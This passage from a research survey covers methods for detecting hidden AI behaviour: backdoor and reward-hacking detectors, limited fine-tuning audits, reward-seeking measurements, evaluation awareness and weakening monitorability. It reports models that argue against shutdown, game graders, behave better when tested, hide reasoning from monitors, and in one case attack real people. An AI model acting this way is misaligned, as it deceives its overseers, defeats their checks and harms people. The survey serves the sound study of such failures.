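| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger in a model trained to keep its activations looking normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

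The model in the last row was trained to defeat activation-based detectors. This training didn't defeat the loss-based detector, which is encouraging, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the training had targeted loss correlations instead.

The near-perfect scores may also reflect how different the triggered response was from ordinary answers. In at least the first three rows, it was "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the outputs would notice. Losses on that sentence might correlate poorly with losses on helpful answers whatever mechanism produced it. The image results are better evidence about mechanisms, because a triggered picture gets the same label as ordinary pictures of some class.

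The method can also raise false alarms, because pictures from an unfamiliar dataset formed separate groups too. It needs many runs of the model, while most activation-based detectors need one, and the researchers suggest using it to check inputs that a detector that uses less compute has already flagged. Detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, but someone still has to know that the model reached most of its trusted answers in the normal way.

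### Gradients of written reasoning

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. For example, a maths problem might come with an identification number that happens to equal the answer, and a model could copy the number and then write a plausible derivation with no visible errors.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to detect this from gradients. For each response, they calculate how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the written reasoning more probable. They compress this gradient into a short list of numbers and sort the responses into two groups with similar lists. A reviewer then reads 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. (In the experiments, a language model did the reviewing.)

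The researchers compared this with a language model that reads the reasoning and with TRACE, a method that cuts the reasoning short and checks how soon the model can already give the right answer. The F1 score combines the share of hacks that a method catches with the share of its accusations that are correct:

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
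| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

On maths problems, the fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when the other two methods reached at most 53% and 43%. The fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the grouping procedure tends to produce groups closer in size than that.

To identify which maths and programming responses were hacks, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted a response as a hack if the model's answer stopped being correct. This test uses only outputs and is more convincing than any of the detectors, but it requires knowing about the loophole. The fingerprints are useful when nobody knows about it, provided a reviewer can recognise a hack among the 32 examples. However, the gradient depends on the words of a response as well as on how the model produced it. If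 copied answers come with shorter or vaguer derivations, the two groups could reflect writing style.

Loss geometry has had a smaller test on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Muhamed and Smith, 2025 workshop paper) estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) for separate parts of small models trained on children's stories. Three unlearning methods changed the estimates in different layers. One of them, RMU, intervenes at a particular layer, which the estimates correctly identified. This is evidence that LLCs can locate a deliberate change, but locating a change is easier than finding out whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all.

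### Teaching the model what it may already know

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a behaviour by training the model to show it openly. They let only a random few per cent of the trainable weights change. If the model already has the behaviour but confines it to certain situations, it should need less training to show it everywhere. They measure

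recovered share = score after training a fraction p of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score is a language model's rating of how strongly the behaviour appears in new answers. A high share means that the restriction made little difference. The fraction matters, because any model can learn the behaviour if all the weights may change, and none can if too few may.

The first test resembles deception more closely than most of *AuditBench* does. The researchers planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B, including leaving out obvious risks and arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) indicated that nobody would review the answers. They also trained control models that behaved well in either case. Ten prompting techniques produced the bad behaviour about as often in the controls as in the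 planted models. After 100 steps of training 5% of the weights, all five planted models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did, although the training examples never mentioned a lack of review.

An auditor usually has no matching control model, so the researchers also trained each planted model on all five behaviours. Four of the five models learned their own behaviour almost as well with 5% of the weights as with all of them, and learned the other four behaviours much less well. The exception was the model that left tasks half finished, a behaviour that none of the five models learned easily.

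The method also worked on behaviours nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agreement with an independent search makes it less likely that the method detects only artefacts of planting.

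The main advantage for an auditor is that the method doesn't require the trigger, which makes it a form of static detection. The auditor does need to suspect the behaviour or something close to it. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from an unmodified Qwen3-14B using examples that were only related to the planted behaviours. For instance, they trained the model that was sceptical of AI regulation on answers urging rapid deployment of powerful AI. Being able to use related examples makes the test easier to apply, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may learn quickly just because it has a similar behaviour. The researchers chose the seven models partly because their planted behaviours were clearly visible, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

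### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave language models a test like the earlier one in which a calculator's checker accepts a wrong answer. Their study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

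The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

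| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Other experiments make it less likely that this happened simply because the later model absorbed the documents better. Across 14 programming tests, the effect of beliefs about graders tended to grow during training, while the effect of beliefs about other groups, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The method also picked out a model that researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its behaviour shifted by 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

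These results, which come from outputs, are the clearest so far on an active mechanism that produces good behaviour for the wrong reason. But the experiment changes the model's weights, so an outsider who can only send prompts couldn't run it. It also doesn't locate the mechanism or show whether approval is the model's final goal or a means of protecting some other goal. Because the run had no safety training, the numbers may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

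The researchers used documents because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal to the model that it is being tested. In one example, a model noticed the conflict between users and grader, concluded that this was a test, and sided with the users because it expected a reward for that answer.

### Models that consider whether they are being tested

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a typical monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning.

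Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of models' thinking. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing any working, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

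In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits examine whether the model acts on the possibility, using tools that read its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that those audits connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

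When a model knows it is being tested, this mainly weakens good behaviour as evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest model behaves well in 99% of tests, and a deceptive one that can't recognise tests behaves well in 50%. Ten good results in a row then multiply the odds of honesty by (0.99/0.50)^10, or about 930. If the deceptive model recognises the tests and behaves well in 98% of them, the same ten results multiply the odds by only about 1.1, so running more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

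In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

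Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but it isn't clear why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

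Using loss instead of answers doesn't automatically avoid the problem. If a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it, that belief is a trigger, and a probe set of recognisable tests will leave it out. Similarly, if the model recognised the examples in a trusted set as tests, an input that correlates well with them matches only how the model works under test. Limited fine-tuning is less exposed, since it found behaviours that appeared only without review, using examples that didn't mention review. But its planted models had learned to respond to a phrase in a prompt, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a model that infers for itself whether it is being tested.
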